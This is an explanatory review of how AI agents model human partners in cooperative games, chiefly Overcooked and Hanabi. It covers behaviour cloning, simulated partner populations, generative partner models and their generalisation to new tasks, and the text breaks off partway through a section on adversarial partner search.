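# Human models in human-AI collaboration and how well they generalise to new tasks

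## What an agent needs to know to work with a person

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system work together on a task whose outcome depends on both. Examples include a household robot that clears the table while someone washes up, and a self-driving car that meets human drivers at a junction. Researchers study it mostly through small cooperative games, where they can count points and swap one player for another. Below, the *agent* is the AI system whose skill as a collaborator is under study, and the *partner* is the person, or the program standing in for a person, that works with it.

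An agent needs to know the task, such as where things are and what each action does, and it needs some expectation of what its partner will do. A *human model* is anything that predicts or imitates what a person will do in a given situation. It can be a separate predictor that the agent consults before each move, or it can be implicit in how the agent acts. For example, an agent that has trained only with copies of itself acts as though the person will behave like another copy, which is usually a poor model of the person.

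### The game and the score

The standard formal setting is the two-player cooperative Markov game. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, build it from six parts: the possible states (a state is a full description of the situation at one moment), the actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted, a reward, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon H, which is the length of the game in steps. Both players receive the same reward. The score of a pair on a task is the total reward it can expect:

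S(agent, partner; task) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, b₀) + R(s₁, a₁, b₁) + … + R(s_H, a_H, b_H) ]

Here s is the state at each step, a is the agent's action, b is the partner's action, and E is the average over all sources of randomness.

Each player follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "If the kettle is empty, fill it; otherwise fetch the cups" is a crude policy for making tea. A *best response* is the policy that scores highest with a partner whose policy is fixed. If your housemate always cooks, the best response is to wash up. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that if an agent could accurately predict what people do in every situation, it could coordinate with them just by learning a best response to those predictions. They add that most research on predicting human decisions deals with very simple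 settings, often a single choice.

Treating the partner's strategy as fixed is also a simplification, because people adapt. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) note in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* that an agent facing a fixed strategy should learn it and play the best response, but that the analysis becomes complicated once the teammate adapts too.

### What a wrong expectation costs

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small decision trees to show why the human model matters more in cooperation than in competition. In each tree, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human does.

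The first game is competitive, so the agent plans against the human's strongest reply. It goes right, which guarantees it at least 3. The human then makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the second game, the two players share one payoff. The agent goes left because the pair will get 8, the best possible result, if the human then chooses well. The human makes a mistake here too, and the pair gets 1, the worst possible result.

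In the competitive game, an opponent's error could only raise the agent's result above what it expected, whereas in the cooperative game, the human's error could only lower it. Suppose going right in the cooperative game had paid a certain 4. If the human picks the good reply with probability p, going left is worth 8p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 7p, which beats 4 only when p is above 3/7, about 43 per cent. Because p depends on the person and isn't given by the rules of the game, the agent can only get it from a human model.

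Carroll and colleagues use this to explain why training against other AI systems produced such strong players of Go and StarCraft but may fail for teamwork. Mixed teams of people and AI did well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, which is some evidence against their view. They reply that the AI's individual skill may explain those results, rather than any coordination with its human teammates.

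### Conventions, and partners who are strangers

A partner who never makes a mistake can still be hard to predict, since many tasks have several equally good solutions. If two friends want to have dinner together, like two restaurants equally, and cannot reach each other, neither can work out where to go by reasoning about the restaurants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), the philosopher David Lewis analysed a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is arbitrary because driving on the left would work as well, and it perpetuates itself because nobody gains by switching alone. Researchers who study collaborating agents use *convention* more loosely, as does the rest of this report, to mean one of several equally good ways to coordinate that a pair has settled on.

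*Self-play*, which trains an agent with copies of itself as partners, is very good at producing conventions. The copies learn together, so they can settle on any convention that works between them, however odd. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would guess.

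Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. Copies of an agent trained by self-play soon agree on a lever and score 1.0, while strangers have to guess and score 0.1 on average. If one lever is worth only 0.9, strangers can both choose it because it is the only one that stands out, and they then score 0.9. Strangers who guess among the other nine levers match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Self-play trains an agent to get the highest score with a copy of itself, so the agent learns to pull one of those nine instead of the lever that would work with a stranger.

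*Cross-play* exposes this weakness by testing agents from separate training runs with each other. The tester records the score of every pairing in a square table, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other cells. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) gives the difference between the two averages as the measure of whether agents can work with strangers. This gap would be about 0.9 for self-play agents in the first lever game. A small gap is weaker evidence than it may seem, because separate runs often share all their code and differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of training. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* proposes a harder test with partners whose implementations also differ in detail, though a person differs from the agent much more than these partners do.

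The problem of working with an unknown partner has two names, the older of which is *ad hoc teamwork*. Stone and colleagues introduce it with a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a park abroad. The bystanders who rush to help have the same aim, but they don't know who has a phone or first aid training, and some of them share no language. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list three assumptions behind the problem, all of which hold in a soccer match among strangers: the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change how they behave, and everyone shares an objective, even if some have further aims of their own.

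*Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a partner not met in training, without practising together first. Mirsky and colleagues class it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every player has exactly the same reward. Hu and colleagues, who formulated the problem, meant the narrower case where the partner is another agent also designed to work with strangers. Their game leaves no time to learn about the partner, whereas work on ad hoc teamwork usually lets the agent learn as it plays. Ad hoc teamwork, the older term, strictly fits a human partner better, because nobody has trained people to work with unfamiliar AI systems, but many experiments with human partners are still called zero-shot coordination.

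### Overcooked

Most of the experiments use a game that Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. By Zhang and colleagues' count, more than 700 papers have since used it to study zero-shot coordination. Two cooks move around a grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup they deliver earns the pair 20 points. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. At each timestep a player chooses one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the player. Carroll and colleagues scored their agents over 400 timesteps, so a score of 200 means ten soups.

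The kitchen's floor plan, or *layout*, determines what kind of coordination the pair needs. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts, which later researchers treat as standard.

| Layout | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around each other in a small shared space where collisions are easy |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each player does what their side of the kitchen makes quick |
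| Coordination Ring | Travelling between opposite corners of a ring-shaped corridor without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Planning jointly, because neither player can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Noticing that it is faster to pass onions across the central counter than to carry them round it |

The ring involves a convention in the sense above, because clockwise and anticlockwise work equally well as long as both cooks choose the same direction. In Forced Coordination, the cooks stand in separate parts of the kitchen (*ZSC-Eval*, 2023), so the weaker cook limits the score (*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, 2024).

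Carroll and colleagues use one moment in Asymmetric Advantages to show where a human model matters. The human is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent is facing a pot that still needs an onion. Given the floor plan, it would be more efficient for the human to turn round and fill the pot while the agent serves the soup. But the human is probably about to pick up a dish and serve the soup. An agent that assumes an ideal partner expects the human to fill the pot, so it heads for its own dish dispenser. Both then go after the same soup, and the pot stays unfilled.

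Overcooked has limits as a test. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions* warns that versions of the game differ vastly in difficulty, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *OvercookedV2*. They added situations that an unfamiliar partner might create to an agent's training, and concluded that most failures with new partners in Overcooked happen because the agent has never seen such situations. They therefore consider the original game a poor test of the harder parts of coordination. Their replacement adds chance events and gives the two players different information. The objection is weaker for human models, because it matters a good deal which unfamiliar situations real people create, but a high score in Overcooked still doesn't prove that an agent has understood its partner.

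### New partners and new tasks

The score has three arguments, and a test can change the partner, the task, or both. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, mention a novice cook who learns a family recipe with their parents and later makes it at home with a spouse. The example stretches to all four test conditions:

| | Familiar task | New task |
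|---|---|---|
| **Familiar partner** | The family recipe, with the parents, in their kitchen | The parents come to cook in the new home |
| **New partner** | The spouse joins in at the parents' house | The spouse, in the new home |

According to Zhang and colleagues, almost all of the 700 papers change only the partner. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* that testing new partners and new layouts separately is not enough, because the two interact. A narrow passage requires careful turn-taking that an open kitchen does not, so success with a new partner in one layout may be weak evidence of success with the same partner in another.

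In research on human models, the top right cell, where an agent meets the same person on a new task, deserves more attention than it gets. The agent could use what it learned about that person on the earlier task, but experiments that recruit new participants for every test cannot measure this. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on modelling partners and found little attention, if any, to models of an individual that carry over from one task to another.

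A "new task" can differ from the old one by a little or a lot, and the parts of the formal game help to grade the difference. The smallest change is a new layout with the same rules. Jha and colleagues define their tasks so that only the starting state, which includes the floor plan, differs, while the transition rule and the reward stay the same, as do Zhang and colleagues. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also belongs here, with 6,000 generated kitchens for training and five unseen ones for the test. Most published results on new tasks involve this kind of change. In these tests the soup still takes three onions, and a person who liked to fetch the dishes in one kitchen may well do so in the next.

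A new goal or recipe changes the reward. The original game has only onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds kitchens with tomatoes and additional orders, where a soup with the wrong mix of ingredients can earn nothing. Tisnikar and colleagues combine three layouts with three recipes to make nine tasks, and in a second test they vary which objects in a flat need cleaning or putting away. A model that has only recorded where a person usually walks is likely to predict wrongly in a new task, because the person now has a reason to walk somewhere else.

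New physical constraints change the transition rule, so an action that used to work no longer does. In one of Tisnikar and colleagues' tests, the partner cannot pick up vegetables, and in another it can neither cut ingredients nor deliver dishes. When the partner tries an action it cannot perform, the state stays the same. This grade is hard to classify as either a new partner or a new task, because the limitation belongs to the partner but changes which joint plans can succeed.

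The largest step in generalisation is to a different activity, with different states and actions. Stone and colleagues proposed a broad evaluation that samples both teammates and tasks, but it draws its tasks from one domain at a time, such as soccer matches against different opponents. People routinely generalise across activities, though imperfectly. Someone who has cooked with a friend for years has a fair idea of how that friend will pack a car.

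## Human models copied from recorded play

The most direct way to build a human model is to record people doing the task and train a network to imitate them, which is called *behaviour cloning*. It is ordinary supervised learning. The network is given a situation and learns to predict the action the person took, just as an image classifier learns to predict the label of a photograph.

### From recordings to a training partner

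Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked and split each recording into two lists, one per player. Each list matches what the kitchen looked like with what that player did next.

The network's input is a list of 64 numbers describing the situation. Most of these give the position, relative to the player, of the other cook, the nearest onion, dish and soup, the dispensers, the serving area, and the nearest pot in each condition from empty to ready. Others give the direction the player is facing, whether there is an empty counter beside them, and where in the kitchen they stand. These hand-made features reduce the amount of training data needed, because the network does not have to learn that the distance to an onion matters. The player's own position transfers less well to new kitchens, since a spot next to a pot in one kitchen can be in a dead end in another.

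From the 64 numbers, a small network computes six probabilities, one for each action. Training adjusts the network to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one recorded step is

loss = −ln p(the action the person took)

where p is the probability that the network gave to that action. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.0. A network that knows nothing and gives each action one sixth pays 1.79 at every step, so a useful clone has to average less than that. If people at a certain spot go left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent, the lowest average loss comes from predicting exactly 70 and 30. When the clone plays, it draws its actions from these probabilities, so its play varies roughly as people's play does.

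To train a collaborator, Carroll and colleagues put the clone inside the game as the second cook. From the agent's side, the clone's moves are then just something that happens in the kitchen. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, give the general formula:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b h(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here h(b | s) is the probability that the fixed partner takes action b in state s, and T is the game's transition rule. The sum is over all the partner's possible actions. The result is a one-player game, in which reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, can search for the highest-scoring policy. The policy it finds is approximately the best response to the clone.

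Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often learned to stand back and let the clone earn the points. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and phased in the clone as the partner on every layout except Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone.

### The 2019 experiment

Carroll and colleagues recruited their players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They discarded recordings that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. This left 12 to 17 recordings per layout, or about 18,000 timesteps. They split these randomly into two groups and trained a clone on each. The agent would practise with the first clone, and the second would serve as the *human proxy*, a human model that replaces real people in a test.

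When paired with copies of themselves, most of the clones scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Two clones would also get stuck walking into each other repeatedly, so Carroll and colleagues made a clone take a random action after three or more timesteps in the same position. People presumably sort out such jams quickly, so the recordings would contain few examples of how to get out of one.

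The main comparison was between an agent trained with the clone and two agents trained without human data. One of the two was trained by self-play. The other came from population-based training, in which three networks trained with each other and altered copies of the best one replaced the worst. Both scored very well with their usual partners but far worse with the human proxy, where they struggled to match even a plain clone used as the agent. The agent trained with the clone did better than both, but worse than an agent trained with the human proxy itself. That gap shows how much performance was lost because the clone was inaccurate.

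A planner, which works out a sequence of moves before acting, suffered more from an inaccurate human model. Carroll and colleagues could run their planners on only two layouts. A planner that knew the proxy's exact policy worked well with it, but when the planner used the other clone as its human model, the pair fell into loops that often lasted for the rest of the game, and they scored little or nothing. To keep the computation manageable, every player in these tests always took its most probable action, so when a wrong prediction left the kitchen unchanged, the planner made the same prediction again. The randomness of an ordinary clone would break many of these loops. Even so, the plans failed because of differences between two clones that had learned from the same kind of players in the same kitchen.

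Sixty people then played with the agents, each playing all five layouts with just one of the three. The agent trained with the clone outscored the other two agents on three layouts and scored about the same as the better of them on the remaining two layouts. Across all layouts, its advantage was statistically significant over self-play (p = .01) and over population-based training (p < .01).

Carroll and colleagues think the differences between layouts came from the quality of the clones and of the training. Both were good in Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, and in these cases the agent and its human partner outscored pairs of people. From the other starting position, training went badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of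 a person, so the agent learned to expect the wrong behaviour from its partner.

The agents' behaviour fits this account. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while its human partner filled the bottom one, whereas the agent trained with the clone used both. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent usually stuck to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until they gave way. The agent trained with the clone took the shorter route when carrying a plate to the pot, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

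The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people learn an agent's quirks during a game and work around them, which mostly helps the agents with the most quirks. The clone never adapts, so an agent trained with it cannot learn to make use of a partner who does.

The result also depends somewhat on which games are included. Many participants did not try to cook and instead got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including these, and when they put the uncooperative ones back, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). Removing them is reasonable in a study of cooperation, but people often test the limits of a new machine, and recordings of two people cooking together contain little of that behaviour.

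The clone might have helped because its randomness exposed the agent to more situations, rather than because it resembled people. Carroll and colleagues consider this unlikely, since population-based training should also have made agents more robust and did not help, but they do not rule it out.

Each kitchen layout had its own recordings, clone, human proxy and agent, so the experiment tested whether a human model carries over to new people, but not whether it carries over to a new layout. The models did carry over to new people, with some qualifications. With this method, adding a sixth layout would have meant recruiting more people and repeating the whole process.

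### Why training against a clone magnifies its errors

A clone is most accurate in situations that appear often in the recordings. When an agent trains with the clone, nothing in its training keeps the agent in those situations, because the agent's reward depends on what the clone does, not on what people would do. If the clone is unrealistically helpful in some rare situation, the agent gets more reward by bringing that situation about.

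Suppose an agent has a familiar routine that will earn 60 points over the rest of the game. It could instead leave its onions on an out-of-the-way counter for its partner to fetch. The pair would earn 100 points if the partner fetched them and 20 if not. If the partner fetches them with probability p, the plan is worth an average of 100p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 80p, which beats the routine only when p is above 0.5. If people would actually fetch the onions 40 per cent of the time, the plan is worth 52 points, and the agent should keep to its routine.

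The clone, however, is trained only on the recordings, in which people rarely left onions there. If they did so four times and the partner fetched the onions three times, the clone's estimate of p is 0.75. The plan then appears to be worth 80, so the agent learns to follow it. With real people it earns 52 on average, 28 less than in training and 8 less than the routine would have earned.

These errors don't even out over many situations, because the agent uses the clone's estimates to choose among plans. When the true probability of a fetch is 0.4, four recorded examples will include at least three fetches about 18 per cent of the time. If the kitchen offers ten odd plans, all equally poor and each with four recorded examples, the chance that at least one looks better than the routine is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86 per cent. The agent ends up with whichever plan the clone overrates most. With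 400 examples of each plan, an estimate above 0.5 would be about four standard errors from the truth, and the problem would almost disappear.

Real training gives the agent far more than ten chances. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues' agent had played 3 million timesteps by the time the clone became its only partner. The recorded human play came to about 18,000 timesteps. A network also does not keep a separate tally for each situation. Where it has no examples, its output depends on how it extends patterns from other situations, and the resulting error can be much larger than sampling error.

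Freihaut and colleagues proved a related limit for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In their three-state example, one player chooses whether the game moves from the first state to the second or the third, and skilled players never choose the third. No amount of recorded skilled play shows how to defend in the third state, so an opponent who goes there on purpose can beat the copy, even though a skilled player would have punished the move. In general, the number of recordings needed grows with the ratio between how often a best-responding opponent would visit a state and how often that state appears in the recordings. It also grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times the data.

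The proof does not cover cooperative games, where nobody is trying to beat the clone, but reinforcement learning still searches for the clone's weak points. Freihaut and colleagues also showed that behaviour cloning comes close to the best that any method can do with a fixed set of recordings, which suggests that the weakness lies more in the data than in the technique. The limit disappears if the learner can ask the expert what to do in situations it reaches itself. For Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues similarly proposed repeatedly recording people playing with the current agent and retraining the clone on those games, though every round needs more human players.

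An average score can hide these weaknesses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote short tests, modelled on unit tests in software engineering, for unusual situations in Overcooked, such as a partner who has left the keyboard or a counter cluttered with dishes. None of the agents they trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65 per cent of the tests. Starting the training games from situations that human pairs had reached made agents more robust on these tests but lowered their average reward in ordinary games, so choosing agents by average reward alone would have favoured the less robust ones.

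### Starting from competent play

One problem is that a clone begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and has to learn everything about the task from scarce human data. These weights amount to a *prior*, what a model assumes before it sees the data, and this prior is that people press buttons at random. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) assume that people usually act closer to optimally than at random, so they start the model with a prior that people play well.

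They first trained an agent by self-play on kitchens drawn from about 10¹³ possible layouts, so it learned to cook in almost any layout. They then copied its weights into a new network and continued training with ordinary behaviour cloning. The network only had to learn from the human data how people depart from good play. In a second version, they froze every layer except the last, so the human data could change only how the network turned its internal summary of the kitchen into an action.

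The cloning data was 32,000 timesteps from 40 layouts, or 800 per layout, whereas Knott and colleagues had earlier used roughly 24,000 for a single layout. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the reduction in data per layout, because the two studies used different inputs. Yang and colleagues replaced the hand-made features, which would be hard to design for so many layouts, with the full game state of 910 numbers.

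In five kitchens outside the cloning data, a plain clone paired with a copy of itself never delivered a soup. The clones that started from competent play scored much closer to the person they were imitating. The cross-entropy losses were similar, though, at 1.60 for the plain clone, 1.70 for the clone with the prior and 1.61 for the version with frozen layers. In real recordings, 40 to 65 per cent of actions are waits, because the game runs too fast for people to act at every step. The plain clone kept its loss low by giving too much probability to waiting, and a model that mostly waits can predict people fairly well but still be useless as a training partner.

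Agents trained with the better clones earned the highest scores on almost all of the five layouts, though sometimes by slim margins. An agent trained with the plain clone did worse than one trained through self-play, the reverse of the 2019 result. So a bad enough human model is worse than assuming people play optimally, at least in kitchens where people differ from a perfect player mainly in speed.

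Yang and colleagues used a simulated person instead of real people, both to generate the data and as the test partner. This simulated person is a program that greedily picks its next job, plans how to do it, and waits on half of all timesteps. A prior of competent play suits it well because it is a competent planner that has been slowed down. Yang and colleagues point out that the program scores far below the optimum, and that two other versions with noisier choices gave similar results in preliminary tests. The method shows that one clone can serve many kitchens with the same rules, but it is still unknown whether the clone captures the habits of real people in those kitchens.

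### Cloned partners since 2025

Larger datasets have not made plain clones reliable. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained clones of human players of the card game Hanabi on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. A Hanabi team that makes three mistakes scores zero. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games, and the three-player clones in 66 and 76 per cent. No human pair scored below 13 out of 25 in the 1,858 two-player games the researchers published.

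To repair the clones, they continued training by self-play with a penalty for straying from the clone's original probabilities. Zero scores then fell below 0.4 per cent. The repaired two-player models predicted 63 per cent of human moves correctly, a loss of 3 and 8 percentage points. Dizdarević and colleagues use these models as human proxies, and the average scores of other agents with them show how much a best response depends on its clone:

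| Agent playing with the human proxies | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of the small published dataset | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone of the small dataset | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a clone of the full dataset | 22.59 | 18.80 |

In the two-player game, an agent trained without any human data scored 21.04, higher than the best response to the small-data clone. The figures for the full dataset are probably too favourable, since the proxies learned from the same games. Dizdarević and colleagues leave checking the proxies against live players to future work.

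Clones can also drift into unfamiliar situations by themselves. If a clone had a 1 per cent chance at each step of leaving familiar situations and could never return, it would have only about a 2 per cent chance of staying in them for 400 steps. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, saw what looks like this effect in the building game Minecraft. They built clones from 18 recorded sessions of five people building houses. The best clone predicted people's next actions well, but after ten minutes it had finished only 41 per cent of a house, compared with 80 per cent for people.

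When Laidlaw and colleagues combined the clone with a planner that looks ahead to the finished house, the figure rose to 75 per cent, and the predictions were only slightly worse. Assistants trained with these combined models did best overall across a range of simulated partners. The chosen assistant then helped 16 real people build houses that were not in its training data, and they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human assistant. A new house is a wider test than a new kitchen because it changes the goal. The human model can handle this because it receives the house plan as an input, so its predictions change with the goal.

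Plain cloning remains a common baseline. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) reports that imitation guided by a model of a person's inner speech scored 151.8 with a human proxy in Cramped Room, compared with 115.8 for a plain clone. The gain was much smaller in Asymmetric Advantages, where the scores were 227.6 and 215.8.

Tests still usually use cloned proxies in place of people. *Moving Out* (2025), which studies people and agents moving objects together, splits its recordings by participant, trains separate agents on each half and pairs agents from different halves. The test partner therefore imitates different people from those the agent learned from, although on the same maps. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses a clone trained on Carroll and colleagues' 2019 recordings as a fixed test partner, and adds a study with real people.

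Zhang and colleagues use the same recordings for their human proxies, and these cover only the five original kitchens. They test their agents on those five and on 100 new ones, but in the new kitchens the agents play with other trained agents, not with human proxies. Their 73 human participants played only in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two of the original kitchens.

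## Simulated partners and recognising the current one

Recording people takes time and money, and a clone trained on the recordings is unreliable in situations they rarely cover. A computer can produce as many simulated partners as an agent needs. Researchers hope that an agent that has practised with enough different partners will cope with a person it has never met. The agent still has to work out during the game what kind of partner it has, since the same move can help one partner and block another.

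### Different seeds and different skill levels

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) built a *partner population*, a set of simulated partners for an agent to train with. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts with 32 agents that train by self-play and differ only in the random seed. These agents never train with each other, so they can settle on different conventions, such as moving in opposite directions round Coordination Ring. The networks in Carroll and colleagues' population-based training, however, trained with each other, which pushes them towards one way of playing.

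The 32 seeds alone would produce only expert partners, and many people are not experts. Strouse and colleagues therefore also kept two earlier copies of each agent, called *checkpoints*. One dates from before any training and acts at random, and the other from the point where the agent earned half its final reward. This made 96 partners without extra training. They then froze the partners and trained a new agent to maximise its average score with them. Because the partners cannot change, the new agent has to do all the adapting. Its network has a memory, so it can adjust to what the partner has done so far in the game.

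The less skilled partners, the checkpoints, made most of the difference. With a human proxy, the agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game when trained on the full population and 4.7 when trained without the checkpoints. With a partner that acted at random, the average fell from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the size and type of the partners' networks added nothing when the checkpoints were included, and recovered only part of the loss when they were left out. The checkpoints probably help because an agent trained only with experts never has to finish a job that its partner has left unfinished.

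In a study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored highest overall (p < .001 against each alternative), and people preferred it to all the others, including an agent trained with a clone. On every layout except Forced Coordination, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spent more time moving than the other agents, which suggests that it got stuck less often. It also used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

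The clone in this comparison learned from half of five recordings per layout, so the result does not show that simulated partners beat human data in general. A later study, described below, used more recordings and fewer simulated partners and found the reverse.

### Partners with preferences of their own

All 96 partners in that population learned from the same reward, so they differ in convention and skill but not in their goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* shows how this can fail in a kitchen where the tomatoes are further away than the onions. Onion soup is quicker to make, and every partner produced by Fictitious Co-Play learned to make only onion soup. If a person prefers tomato soup and starts filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent trained with these partners adds onions and ruins the soup.

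The remedy is to give some training partners a hidden reward. The researchers list events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and give each a random weight. A partner's hidden reward is the weighted sum of the events that occur. Each of these partners trains alongside another agent that plays for the ordinary score. A partner with a large weight on picking up tomatoes learns to fetch them even when this wastes time. The researchers then discard partners that behave too much alike and mix the rest with partners that play for the ordinary score.

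With a scripted partner that only ever puts tomatoes into pots, the hidden-reward agent scored 278, while agents trained with three other kinds of population scored between 16 and 23. The scores were closer with real players. In games where the person preferred onions, the hidden-reward agent scored 340 and the others between 325 and 344, but it was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot someone had begun to fill with them. The method also depends on the researchers' list of events, because a preference that no event describes will be missing from the population.

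### Generating partners instead of storing them

A population of simulated partners is finite, so a person's way of playing may fall between its members. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced GAMMA, a method that replaces the population with a generative model, a network that can produce new examples resembling its training data.

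The first step is to collect games, either by having members of a simulated population play 100,000 games with each other or by using recordings of people playing.

The second step is to train two networks together. The *encoder* reads a recorded game and computes a *latent representation*, a short list of numbers that summarises what the network has observed. Here it is a list of 16 numbers, z, that describes how one of the players behaved. The *decoder* receives z and the game so far, and predicts that player's next action. Training reduces

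loss = −Σ ln p(action taken | z, game so far) + β · KL( q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I) )

The sum runs over the steps of the game, and its terms are the same cross-entropy loss that trains an ordinary clone, except that the decoder also takes z as an input. An ordinary clone trained on both clockwise and anticlockwise players has to average them, and may hesitate at every corner. With z, the decoder can imitate each kind of player separately.

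The second part of the loss penalises the encoder when q, the probability distribution it gives for z, is far from a standard bell curve centred on zero. KL measures that distance, and the weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this term, the encoder could place the recorded games at isolated points, and a random point between them might decode into nonsense.

In the third step, the generative model supplies training partners. At the start of each practice game, the program draws a random z from the bell curve, and the decoder plays the whole game as the partner described by that z. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning to score well on average across these partners, some of which blend the habits of several members of the original population.

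A small amount of human data can change which partners the model generates. Liang and colleagues run the encoder on human recordings, take the average z, and centre the bell curve there instead of at zero. They also continue training the decoder on the recordings. The model has already learned how to cook from simulated games, so the human data is needed only to show which kinds of cook are common. But training on a few recordings can also make the resulting agent worse. In an early trial on their harder layout, the agent scored 34 with real players when they retrained both the encoder and the decoder, compared with 104 when they retrained only the decoder.

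The main test had 80 participants and two layouts, Counter Circuit and a new version of it called Multi-Strategy Counter, which has both onions and tomatoes. Besides human recordings and Fictitious Co-Play, Liang and colleagues used two other simulated populations. Members of the maximum-entropy population earn a bonus for varied actions. CoMeDi trains its members to play in ways that are incompatible with each other, with a safeguard against deliberate sabotage. In the table, "direct" means the agent trained with the population itself or with a plain clone of the recordings.

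| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-Strategy, direct | Multi-Strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum-entropy population, steered by human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

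The generative model brought a statistically significant gain in six of the eight direct comparisons. The exceptions were the maximum-entropy population on Counter Circuit and the human recordings on Multi-Strategy Counter, where the average fell. Liang and colleagues report that the steered agent beat the best earlier methods by 60 and 43 per cent, but the leads calculated from their scores are 20 and 9 per cent. The 9 per cent lead, over an agent trained with a plain clone, is not significant (p = .43).

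The clone beat Fictitious Co-Play on both layouts, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues had found. Liang and colleagues trained 8 seeds instead of 32, which may explain part of the reversal. A ranking of the two approaches therefore means little without the number of recordings and the population size.

The generative model can blend the strategies in its training data, but it can't produce one that is entirely absent. On Multi-Strategy Counter, no member of the CoMeDi population had learned to use tomatoes, so the model trained on their games never produced a partner who used them.

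### Searching for the partners that cause trouble

Drawing z at random wastes practice on partners the agent can already handle. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called GOAT, in which a second network, the adversary, chooses z to find the agent's weaknesses.

In a cooperative game, an adversary that controls the partner's actions and is rewarded when the pair does badly learns sabotage, which is a poor model of someone who is trying to help. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore freeze the decoder. The adversary can pick any z, but the decoder still turns z into actions, and it was trained only to play like the population it learned from.

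That population includes some hopeless players, so the adversary also needs the right goal. Its reward is the *regret*:

regret = score of the partner with a copy of itself − score of the partner with the agent

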